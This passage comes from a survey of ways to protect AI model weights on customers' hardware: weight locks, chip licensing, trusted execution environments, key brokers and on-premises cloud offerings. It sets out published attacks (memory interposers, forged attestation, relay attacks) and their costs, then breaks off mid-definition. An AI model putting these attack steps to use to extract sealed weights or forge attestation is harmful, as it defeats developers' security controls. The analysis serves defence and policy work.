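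Choosing influential numbers matters because large models can tolerate a lot of damage to the others. Li and colleagues tried the older HPNN lock, which flips the signs of selected numbers, on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. In most tests, it made the models only slightly worse. With LLA, random wrong keys made all four unusable. Li and colleagues calculated that a 7,168-bit key would add less than 0.1 percent to the amount of arithmetic. They ran their tests on an ordinary workstation, so neither the calculation nor the tests show how fast a finished chip would be.

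They also attacked the lock with a program that compared its guesses with the answers of a working copy. Within two hours on one GPU, the program restored at most 86 percent of the original positions when the lock protected 256 numbers, and at most 38 percent when it protected 8,192. That is very little effort for a valuable model, and someone who kept trying for a month might restore more.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the key in the chip or run unauthorized models on it. A recipient who could run test programs might work out the secret order from the results. The researchers also acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the protected part of the network to imitate a working copy. That part is only one of the model's many blocks, so replacing it should take much less computing power than retraining the whole model.

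### Thieves and owners

Device binding, like a license server, works best against a thief who has only the weights file. It can remove an easy way for competitors to get models that a developer ships inside cars or medical scanners.

The owner of an authorized device is in a much better position to attack the model, because the device unlocks it for them. As with other locks, the owner can copy the weights if they appear in memory as plaintext. Many of the security claims don't cover attacks by the owner. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorized hardware. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of a model and keeps the keys in protected hardware. It notes that users can readily inspect the memory of their own devices, but leaves physical attacks and leaked keys out of scope.

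The owner can also share the model without extracting anything, by connecting the authorized device to the internet and letting other people send it prompts. One device can answer only so many prompts, so binding limits how many people the owner can serve, but not who they are. Binding weights to a type of chip is weaker still if anyone can buy that chip.

### Repairs, resale and new chips

When a bound device breaks, its owner needs a new permission even if they have a complete backup of the files. With Naskar's design, the developer could encrypt the short model key for the replacement device, which takes almost no computing. But the developer would first have to check that the old device had really failed. Otherwise, a customer could falsely report a breakdown and end up with two working copies. A lease would help, because the developer could stop renewing the old device's permission.

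Clifford and colleagues suggest chaining the fingerprints of several devices when a model runs across all of them. The key then has to change if any one device fails. If a server has eight GPUs, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one fails that year. Binding to a type of GPU would avoid this problem but would let the model run on every GPU of that type. Clifford and colleagues also suggest tolerating small hardware differences, which would help with aging chips but make a fingerprint easier to match.

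When a hospital sells an old scanner, the buyer may also get a working model, even though the developer never agreed to supply them. The hospital also can't move the model to its new scanner without the developer's help.

The company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), each chip runs one model at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. This leaves no separate weight file to copy, but a customer who wants a different model needs a different chip.

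### Licensing the chips themselves

Some governance proposals restrict the chips rather than the model. In offline licensing, a chip needs a valid license to run at full speed, but not a constant internet connection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version from RAND in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of its processors in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of calculations, so that governments could pause large AI projects by refusing to renew it.

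Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out how to build such a license into the chip. Thousands of small security circuits would each control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. They would work as follows:

1. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a license for that number.
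3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops its part of the chip from working.

The owner can't reuse an old license because it doesn't match the new random number. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The main design stores only public keys on the chip, so there is no secret there to steal, though anyone who stole the authority's private keys could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them.

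Nobody sells such a chip yet. Ansari judges that embedded off-switches need research and development, and cites an estimate that similar on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggests starting with chips that visibly show if someone has tampered with them, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

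Device binding limits where a particular model can run, while a chip license limits how much computing a particular chip can do, usually regardless of which model it runs. If someone steals plaintext weights, chip licensing doesn't stop them from running the model on older chips, on new chips built without the licensing mechanism, or on a licensed chip whose allowance hasn't run out.

Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, about what a large training project might need, but running a finished model takes far fewer. For example, 500 gigabytes of weights would fit across eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who needs only eight GPUs can look for old ones, or spend months unlocking a few by hand.

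Checking where chips are is less restrictive than licensing them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund stresses that the location-checking software it supports could not switch off or slow down a chip, even one that had been moved. Location checks could help a government find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't show whether the chips were running stolen weights.

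## Sealed execution on the recipient's hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let a machine hold plaintext weights that its owner can't read. So far, companies have mostly sold this technology to keep customers' data secret from whoever operates the machine. Model developers would use it to keep their weights secret from the customer who operates the machine. Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE says its new standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

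### From encrypted file to sealed model

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, which wants to run it on its own server. The server has an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, a combination that Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The whole process would work like this:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the bank's operating system never receives, and detects any attempt to alter the memory from outside. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and encrypt their traffic with the processor and with each other.
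2. During startup, the hardware computes a measurement of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
3. The software asks a key broker for the key to the weights. The broker answers with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, inside the TEE. The processor signs a report that ties together the measurement, the challenge and the public key, and the GPUs provide signed reports of their own.
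5. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that the measurement is on its approved list, that the challenge is the current one and that no revocation applies.
6. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the software in that TEE has the private key that opens it.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering prompts.
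8. The software renews its lease at regular intervals. If it can't, it stops answering and wipes the key and the weights.

The challenge stops the bank from recording a good report, changing the software and then sending the old report again. If the bank instead forwarded the challenge to an honest machine and passed that machine's report back as its own, the broker would accept the report. But because of the temporary key, only the honest machine could decrypt the key that the bank received in return.

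This arrangement fixes the main weakness of an ordinary license server, which relies on a program that the recipient can edit. If the bank removes the renewal check, the measurement changes and the broker doesn't send the key. If the bank disconnects the network, it can use the weights only until the current lease expires. Enforcing that expiry still requires a clock the bank can't slow down, and the Agentic AI Foundation leaves each deployment team to find a suitable one.

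Asad and Grunseid write that the weights also stay encrypted in GPU memory. But the encrypted paths they measure are all connections, carrying data copies between processor and GPU, commands from the processor, and traffic between GPUs. A cautious developer should assume, as Jain and colleagues write, that the GPU's own memory holds plaintext behind access restrictions.

### What a measurement leaves open

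A matching measurement proves that a machine has started the approved software, but not that the software is safe. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, an approved program that contains an export function still has that function inside a TEE. The function might be a command that saves the model to disk or, less obviously, a crash report that includes a copy of memory. The bank could then obtain the weights without breaking encryption or changing code.

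Someone therefore has to read the software before the developer approves it, and programs for running large models are long and change often. Every update also produces a new measurement. If the bank needs to install an urgent security fix, it has to wait for the developer to review the new version and add it to the list, or do without the model. A smaller program would be easier to check but might lack features that make the model fast.

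Fine-tuning makes the review harder. If the bank trains the model on its own records, the new weights still contain most of what the developer wanted to protect, so the training software has to run in a TEE too, and the fine-tuned model has to stay there.

A measurement can also cover less than the developer expects. Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing services, found this when it built a system for releasing keys. Its customers run programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. One confidential virtual machine can start many containers, but the hardware measures only what is present when the machine launches. Two containers on the same machine therefore had identical attestations, even if one was the approved model server and the other a program for copying files. Any container could have requested a key meant for another.

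Confidential AI had to give each program its own identity, which the broker checks along with the measurement of the machine. The identity includes the options used to start the program, because the approved software could behave differently with other settings. A container that runs the approved program with the wrong options gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. The company also doesn't trust the software that assigns containers to machines, since the customer controls it and could use it to misidentify a program.

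### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE released the WCM in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a specification, a software kit and a set of tests. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights, lists the measurements of approved software and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key broker, sign it.

The bank could write a more permissive manifest and sign it with its own keys, so the broker can't rely on signatures alone and keeps a record of which manifest to follow. The developer also has to trust the custodian, because whoever controls the broker could release the key to anyone. In Confidential AI's design, the broker also runs in a TEE, which would make it harder for its operator to release the key improperly.

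The WCM's renewal rule is a form of lease. If the software doesn't renew its authorization within a set interval, it must stop serving the model and wipe its key. This cuts off access only if the software also clears the decrypted weights from memory, because it can run those without the key.

Anyone can try the standard with a public demonstration. Siddique ran it for the Agentic AI Foundation with two versions of a model server. The broker released the key to the approved version and refused it to the modified one, whose measurement was not on the list. But the hardware evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and no model was involved. According to Pogorelec, the broker and the model server were parts of one ordinary Python program. The demonstration shows that the broker decides correctly when it receives accurate evidence, but it can't show that a real bank would be unable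 to read a real key.

The 91 conformance tests have similar limits. They are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, and cover signatures, key release, key handling while a model runs, and records of which models derive from which. OPAQUE's own software passes all of them, and they could help another company check whether its broker follows the same rules. But the tests use made-up certificates instead of the processor makers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic checks of GPU evidence, which are essential for any large model.

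OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 GPU and separate confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. The AMD and Intel servers were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which are reasonable places to test the protocol. But a bank can open the case of its own server, which a cloud customer can't do with a rented one. Physical access matters because a broker can't tell a genuine signature from one made with a key extracted from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware.

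### Prompts and weights

A TEE can protect the bank's prompts from the model's developer, the developer's weights from the bank, or both. The hardware can be the same, but the software differs. Software that protects the prompts must never send them to the developer, and software that protects the weights must give the bank's administrators no login, no view of the memory and no way to save the model.

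Companies often advertise the first kind of protection, which is easy to mistake for the second. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises "zero operator access". According to its guide *Isolate data from your own operators*, this means that no AWS employee or system can log in to the host computers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The guide describes shutting out the customer's own operators as an extra step, which involves building a special system image that supports attestation. A customer could therefore still read everything on a machine that has zero operator access in AWS's sense.

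### Closed models in customers' data centers

Google and AWS now offer closed models on machines in customers' buildings. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Google's Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own sites. The customer buys Nvidia Blackwell systems from Google or another seller, and Google describes the service as "fully managed". Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* reported that Gemini was in preview on these systems in April 2026.

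Buck, an Nvidia executive, writes that confidential computing keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted, so that unauthorized parties, including the infrastructure's operators, can't see or alter them. Buck doesn't say the same of Gemini's weights, but lists AI models among the things that a separate service in Google's public cloud protects. Google may well seal the weights on customers' machines too, but neither company's announcement describes how.

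Google also offers an air-gapped version, which the US government has authorized for secret and top-secret work. It has no connection to outside networks, so a broker on Google's side couldn't revoke the model by refusing a renewal. Google would have to rely on leases that someone carries in by hand, a broker inside the customer's site, or staff who can switch the model off.

AWS launched its version, AWS AI Factories, in December 2025 and added Anthropic's Claude models on December 2, 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) explains that customers provide space and power, while AWS installs and operates the machines, which contain Nvidia GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium chips. Prompts and answers stay on the site, and Anthropic can't see what customers send to the model. Nitro v7, a new generation of Amazon's security hardware, extends zero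 operator access to both kinds of chip.

Amazon adds that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, which presumably cover the weights. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, cites Amazon as saying that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises for the first time. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found nothing on who owns the weights, no suggestion that customers may take them away and no independent check of zero operator access.

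OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, according to *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) and *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026). Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reach these sites through Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. OpenAI had already made its leading models available through Bedrock in AWS's own data centers (OpenAI, 2026).

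| Deployment | Where the machine is | Who administers it | Protection of prompts | Weights sealed from the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Customer's site | Google, as a managed service | Encrypted, including from infrastructure operators | Not stated in the announcements |
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | Customer's site | AWS | AWS and Anthropic have no access | Unclear; AWS says it meets Anthropic's requirements |
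| OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories | Customer's site | AWS | AWS and OpenAI have no access | Unclear |
| A model under the WCM | Customer's site or a cloud | Customer or its cloud company | Depends on the approved software | Yes, if the hardware and software hold |

The AI Factories look more like hosted access in the customer's building than a model handed over to the customer. AWS runs the machines, so the customer doesn't need administrator rights, which tools for copying a model out of memory require at a minimum. The sites also stay connected to a regular AWS cloud region for management. Business Quarter reports that installation usually takes three to six months once the building is ready, so this option suits large organizations rather than someone with a single server.

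Cornelißen writes for customers and sees their dependence as the drawback. A customer is now much better able to say whether the provider sees its data, but it can't be sure of keeping the model if the provider withdraws it or a government bans its export. For a developer, the same dependence is a way to revoke the model. However, the dependence seems to come mainly from AWS's control of the service, and it's unclear how long a site would keep working if the customer cut the connection. Cornelißen found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes fully offline operation.

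### The cost in speed

Early measurements on Nvidia's H100 suggested that confidential mode slows inference only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that it reduced tokens per second by 4 to 8 percent, and by less when the GPU processed many requests at once or long inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), a team at Mozilla, measured a larger loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They ran two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion weights, on a single rented H100. In confidential mode, users waited 22 and 28 percent longer for the first token, and total output fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent from the normal speed. The paper reports the drop in output as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed.

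Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and traced most of the slowdown in confidential mode to communication. The GPUs calculate as fast as they do in normal mode, but each command the processor sends them is encrypted and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one synthetic test, the processor sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled all the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 2.6 in confidential mode.

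A busy GPU therefore loses less speed. If it answers 50 users in the same step, they share the fixed overhead of the commands. Encrypting traffic between GPUs, however, takes longer as the amount of traffic grows. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 percent of its speed when spread over four GPUs and about 3 percent over eight.

| Test | GPUs | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
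| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith, 7 billion weights | One H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith, 30 billion weights | One H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software, worst settings | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The tests used different models and software, so the table doesn't show which GPU is better. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they compared both modes on the same machine and published the bad results with the good ones. A customer who needs 100 GPUs without protection would need about 103 at a 3 percent loss and about 118 at 15 percent. The extra GPUs are a real expense, but the slowdown is far smaller than with fully homomorphic encryption, and a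 bank that otherwise couldn't have the model would probably accept it.

### Shielding part of a model

Many older designs kept only a few layers or the most important weights in a TEE and left the rest of the model on an unprotected GPU. TEEs were then available only on CPUs, which run neural networks much more slowly than GPUs do. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown from moving a whole network into a TEE at up to 50 times.

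Papers from that period often cite the lack of GPU TEEs as the reason for partial designs. That reason no longer holds in data centers, because Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100. Partial designs remain relevant for phones, cars and small devices whose AI chips have no such protection.

The exposed part can reveal much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues studied image-recognition networks fine-tuned from a public model. In their attack, the device's owner copies the exposed layers, fills the gaps with layers from the public model and trains the combination on answers from the protected network. The designs they tested were considerably weaker than a fully shielded network. Shielding more layers helped, but the right number varied with the network and the task, so a developer couldn't apply a simple rule such as protecting the last three layers.

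Zhang and colleagues proposed dividing the model before training it. Their method leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. In their tests, this protected the private part as effectively as running the entire network in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs that shielded only part of the model.

That works for a company that has adapted someone else's open-weight model, because the exposed part was already public. It doesn't help a developer that has trained a new model from scratch and wants to keep all of it secret. An attacker couldn't replace the missing layers with ones from a public model, but would still have the exposed layers and would need to train only the missing ones. *Amulet*'s method of disguising the weights before they leave the TEE suits this case better, because it leaves no original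 layers exposed.

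## Attacks on sealed hardware by the person who owns it

Intel and AMD design the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in their server processors to resist hostile software, and rely on whoever runs the server to keep attackers away from the machine itself. That works well when a bank rents a server in a cloud company's guarded data center. But when a developer sends sealed weights to the bank's own server, the developer has to rely on the bank to guard the machine, even though the bank is the possible attacker.

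### What the chip makers exclude

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which run confidential virtual machines, both encrypt the server's memory, so a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere gets only scrambled data. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that both companies exclude from their threat models attacks with an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and the memory while the server is running.

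Intel and AMD continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope after researchers used an interposer to break both companies' products in October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that could let an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD issued fixes but still placed the attack outside its threat model, so developers can't count on it to fix future physical attacks.

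The exclusion has a technical reason. Intel's older TEE for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version had to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the server version dropped the protections against tampering with memory and replaying old data, and adopted a simpler form of encryption, which their attack exploited.

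### Attacks with an interposer

Server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and for some programs the pattern of repeats reveals a secret key. Chuang and colleagues used this on fully updated Intel servers to extract the key that authenticates a machine's attestation reports.

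Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which an owner has.

With the extracted key, the researchers could sign a report describing any software they liked. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let programs, including a chat interface for a language model, pass Nvidia's check while running outside any TEE. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software.

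TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that changes what the memory holds by discarding new data before it arrives. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new. It still decrypts correctly because the hardware does not check whether it is the latest version. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this was the first such attack to work on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

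The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, not counting labor and research. Someone can install the device in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The researchers could interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, but they got furthest with Intel's:

- They switched another user's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original data, leaving its attestation unchanged. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of switching on debugging.
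- They gave a virtual machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation while running whatever they wanted.

Intel's optional stronger memory protection prevents the first attack but not the second. Either attack would be enough to steal sealed weights. The bank could let the approved software decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory, or it could run its own program disguised as the approved software and request the key from the key broker.

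The equipment for TEE.fail and DDRop fits the smallest budget on RAND's scale, up to $1,000. University teams with far more skill than a typical hobbyist developed the attacks, but the DDRop team released its circuit designs and attack code, so the next attacker needs much less skill.

### Attacks without opening the case

An owner may be able to attack the hardware without touching it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD servers. Both require control of the hypervisor, the program that starts and manages virtual machines. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted, so AMD accepts that it should fix these flaws.

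When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table that records who may use each part of memory. In Mior, a team at ETH Zurich made the startup finish normally while part of this table remained unprotected. The team could then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and this attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious virtual machine obtained attestation reports that described a harmless one. The researchers tested only one current processor but think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

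Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's fast internal memory. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To make this easier, they changed the machine's software to pause while the key was within reach, but they say a known technique could do the same in a real attack. *SKYFALL*, the team's own summary, reports that the attack also exposed some of AMD's decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

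Copying terabytes of weights through such a leak might be too slow to be practical, but the owner already has the encrypted weights on disk and needs only the 32-byte key.

Updates fix these flaws only on machines that install them, and an owner who wants the weights has reason not to. The broker therefore has to refuse machines running old versions. It can detect them because, as Rezabek and colleagues explain, attestation covers the processor's microcode as well as the software loaded at startup. But a strict broker would also cut off honest customers still waiting for an update from their server's manufacturer. AMD dated its first Mior fix August 12, 2026, and planned to give manufacturers the remaining firmware only in December.

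More flaws are likely. Mior was at least the third published attack on the same AMD table in little more than a year. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one of the earlier attacks, Fabricked, also gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation. The fix for Fabricked had no effect on Mior. Intel's TDX software also had critical flaws, which were among those Intel and AMD disclosed in November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*.

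### Attestation passed on from another machine

Attested TLS adds attestation of the computer at the other end to TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine machine but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

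A relay could trick a key broker into sending the model's key to the wrong computer if the broker relied on such a connection alone and did not also encrypt the key for the TEE named in the report. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a relay against a well-designed connection works only if a private key has leaked from the hardware, which would take a physical attack. This is reassuring for someone renting a server from a careful cloud company, but less so for a developer whose customer owns the server and has physical access to it.

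Researchers have proposed two repairs. *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks that the attestation comes from the machine whose TEE received the request. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the attestation to a temporary key that the server creates for each connection. Both depend on the TEE keeping its keys secret, so neither protects against TEE.fail.

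The table gives the state of the fixes in mid-November 2026, except for the relay attacks, where it is July.

| Attack | Guarantee broken | Access needed | Equipment | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and of data in AMD's virtual machines | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | None planned; Intel can't change the encryption with an update |
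| DDRop | Intel's attestation and memory secrecy; integrity of memory on AMD | One short visit and control of the system software | $159 in parts | Intel's stronger mode stops some of the attacks but not forged attestation |
| Mior | AMD's attestation, and the secrecy and integrity of memory | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | First firmware in August; the rest planned for December |
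| Skyfall | Secrecy of data on AMD processors | Control of the hypervisor | None | Microcode in August; further firmware planned for November |
| Relay attacks | Link between attestation and connection | Ability to redirect the connection | None | No general fix; standards work under way |

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one opened machine

If an owner copies the weights out of one machine's memory, the developer loses control of that version of the model. An owner who steals an attestation key can also unlock later versions without attacking any hardware again.

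Suppose the bank has extracted such a key and asks the broker for a new model. On an ordinary computer, the bank writes a report containing the broker's challenge, the measurement of the approved software and its own public key, then signs the report with the extracted key. The report passes every check, so the broker sends the model's key, encrypted so that the bank can decrypt it. If the broker also asks for evidence about the GPU, the bank may be able to pass on a report from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

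The bank then has the plaintext weights on an unprotected computer. The bank's program can ignore the lease because the approved software that would have enforced it never ran. The stolen key is also small enough to email, so someone who has never owned a suitable server could use it. They would need a customer account, but they could try the key with any developer whose broker accepts that type of processor.

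Forged reports leave one clue because, as Sakurai explains, the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the chip it came from. A broker can refuse a request if the same chip is requesting keys for several customers, or if the request comes from a machine that the bank has supposedly retired. A careful attacker would use the attestation key only when the bank's real server could plausibly have made the request.

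DDRop and Mior forge reports without extracting the key, so the attacker has to keep using the manipulated server. That limits how widely they can share the attack, but the broker still can't distinguish a forged report from a genuine one.

### Better memory encryption

The most direct fix would be encryption that never produces the same result twice and that rejects old data. Intel's TEE for personal computers already changed its encryption with every write, and Sakurai writes that it resisted this type of attack. But Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. To reject old data, a processor also has to track the latest version of every block of memory and protect that record from tampering, which is much harder for a terabyte than for 512 megabytes.

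Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future, and Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. New hardware with better memory encryption would stop a skilled owner from using TEE.fail or DDRop, but it wouldn't necessarily stop software attacks such as Mior, and it wouldn't protect the plaintext weights in a GPU's own memory. A state might also have laboratories that can examine the chips directly, so it would be unwise to rely on better memory encryption alone.

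### Lists of processors and proof of location

A broker can reject unknown chips. In Sakurai's design, an organization signs a list of the processors it manages, identifying each by the unique number in its attestation or certificates. The broker checks that number against the list along with the rest of the evidence, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, although AMD's seems to be only for cloud companies.

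Such a list would stop someone who buys a used server, extracts its attestation key and applies for weights. But Sakurai assumes the attacker can't physically reach the machines on the list. If the bank runs the model on its own server, the list has to include a machine that the bank can physically open.

Proof of location has the same problem. Rezabek and colleagues try to prove that a virtual machine runs in a particular cloud company's data center by combining the processor's attestation with evidence from a separate security chip that the company has certified. They treat the company as a neutral party because it would lose more in reputation and future business if caught attacking its own servers than it could gain. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking private software, similarly recommends that a neutral company host the hardware, since a party with a reason to cheat shouldn't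 have physical access to it.

For weights, this would mean putting the server in a data center that neither the developer nor the customer runs. A skilled customer would then have to break into a guarded building, or bribe someone inside, to install a $159 device. That is a large improvement, but the customer could no longer keep the model on its own premises. Even an accurate proof of location would not protect a server in the bank's basement, because it would only confirm that the bank has physical access to it.

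Neutral hosting protects less well against a state, which can order a company in its territory to give it access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such orders among the ways an attacker could install an interposer. They also mention tampering during delivery, which could happen before the server reaches the neutral company. The developer therefore has to consider which country the data center is in and who handled the hardware on the way there.

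### Seals and staff

If the server has to stay with the customer, the developer can try to protect its case. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests asking an outside body to certify the site and the hardware, and adding sensors that detect physical access, as Apple does. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared register of trusted machines, accepts tamper-evident radio tags as one form of proof. According to Sakurai, it also sends members to inspect machines in person.

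A seal that shows someone has opened the server may deter a bank, which has contracts and a reputation to lose. But an inspector who finds the seal broken three months later can't recover the weights. A sensor that erases the keys as soon as someone opens the case would be more useful, provided it works without mains power and the owner can't disable it first. It would also erase the keys when a technician replaces a faulty fan, so honest customers would need a quick way to get new keys. A state could buy several identical enclosures and practice on them until it could open one unnoticed.

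The developer or a cloud company can also have its own staff run the server, as AWS does at its customers' sites. This helps against software attacks as well as physical ones, because the customer no longer controls the hypervisor or the BIOS. To install an interposer, the customer would need a few minutes alone with the machine or the help of someone who works on it. If the server stays on the customer's premises, this is probably the best defense against a skilled owner, but it is expensive and gives the customer less control over the machine. A state could still recruit or threaten an employee, or use its police to get access to a server in its own country.

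### Revoking a compromised chip

When a developer learns that someone has extracted a chip's attestation key, the broker can stop accepting reports from that chip. Sakurai notes that revocation through the manufacturer may take time, because somebody has to report the problem and the manufacturer has to act on it. An organization that keeps its own list can remove a chip right away, and checking for removed chips adds almost no delay.

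Revocation prevents the attacker from using that chip to get the next model, or a new key for the current one. If stealing another attestation key takes weeks, revocation may be enough to stop a skilled owner from collecting every new release. But a state could compromise several chips in advance and switch to another whenever the broker rejects one.

As with Blu-ray players, the developer also has to find out about the theft, and a customer who wants the weights will not report it. Even a quick response is likely to come too late to protect the current model, because the owner can copy the plaintext weights within hours, and the copies work without a key from the broker.

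## Cryptography that never exposes the weights

An owner who breaks into a sealed server can copy the weights because the processor has to decrypt them before using them. Some cryptographic proposals would remove this step by giving the recipient a file that runs the model, or performs most of its computation, without ever exposing the plaintext weights. Security would then depend little on who owned the server or what they attached to it.

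### What an ideal lock would do

Cheng and colleagues call their version of this goal OML, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Recipients could run the model on their own machines, the developer could charge for each use, and the model would give good answers only to requests the developer had approved in advance.

The definition starts with an ordinary model *M*, which turns an input *x* into an answer *M*(*x*). The developer converts it into a locked model *M*_oml, which takes an input and a permission token. To get a token, the recipient computes a short code *h*(*x*) from the input and sends it to the developer, who uses a secret key to turn the code into the token *p*ₓ. Let *d* measure the difference between two answers, and *T* the cost of computing one. The locked model has to meet three requirements:

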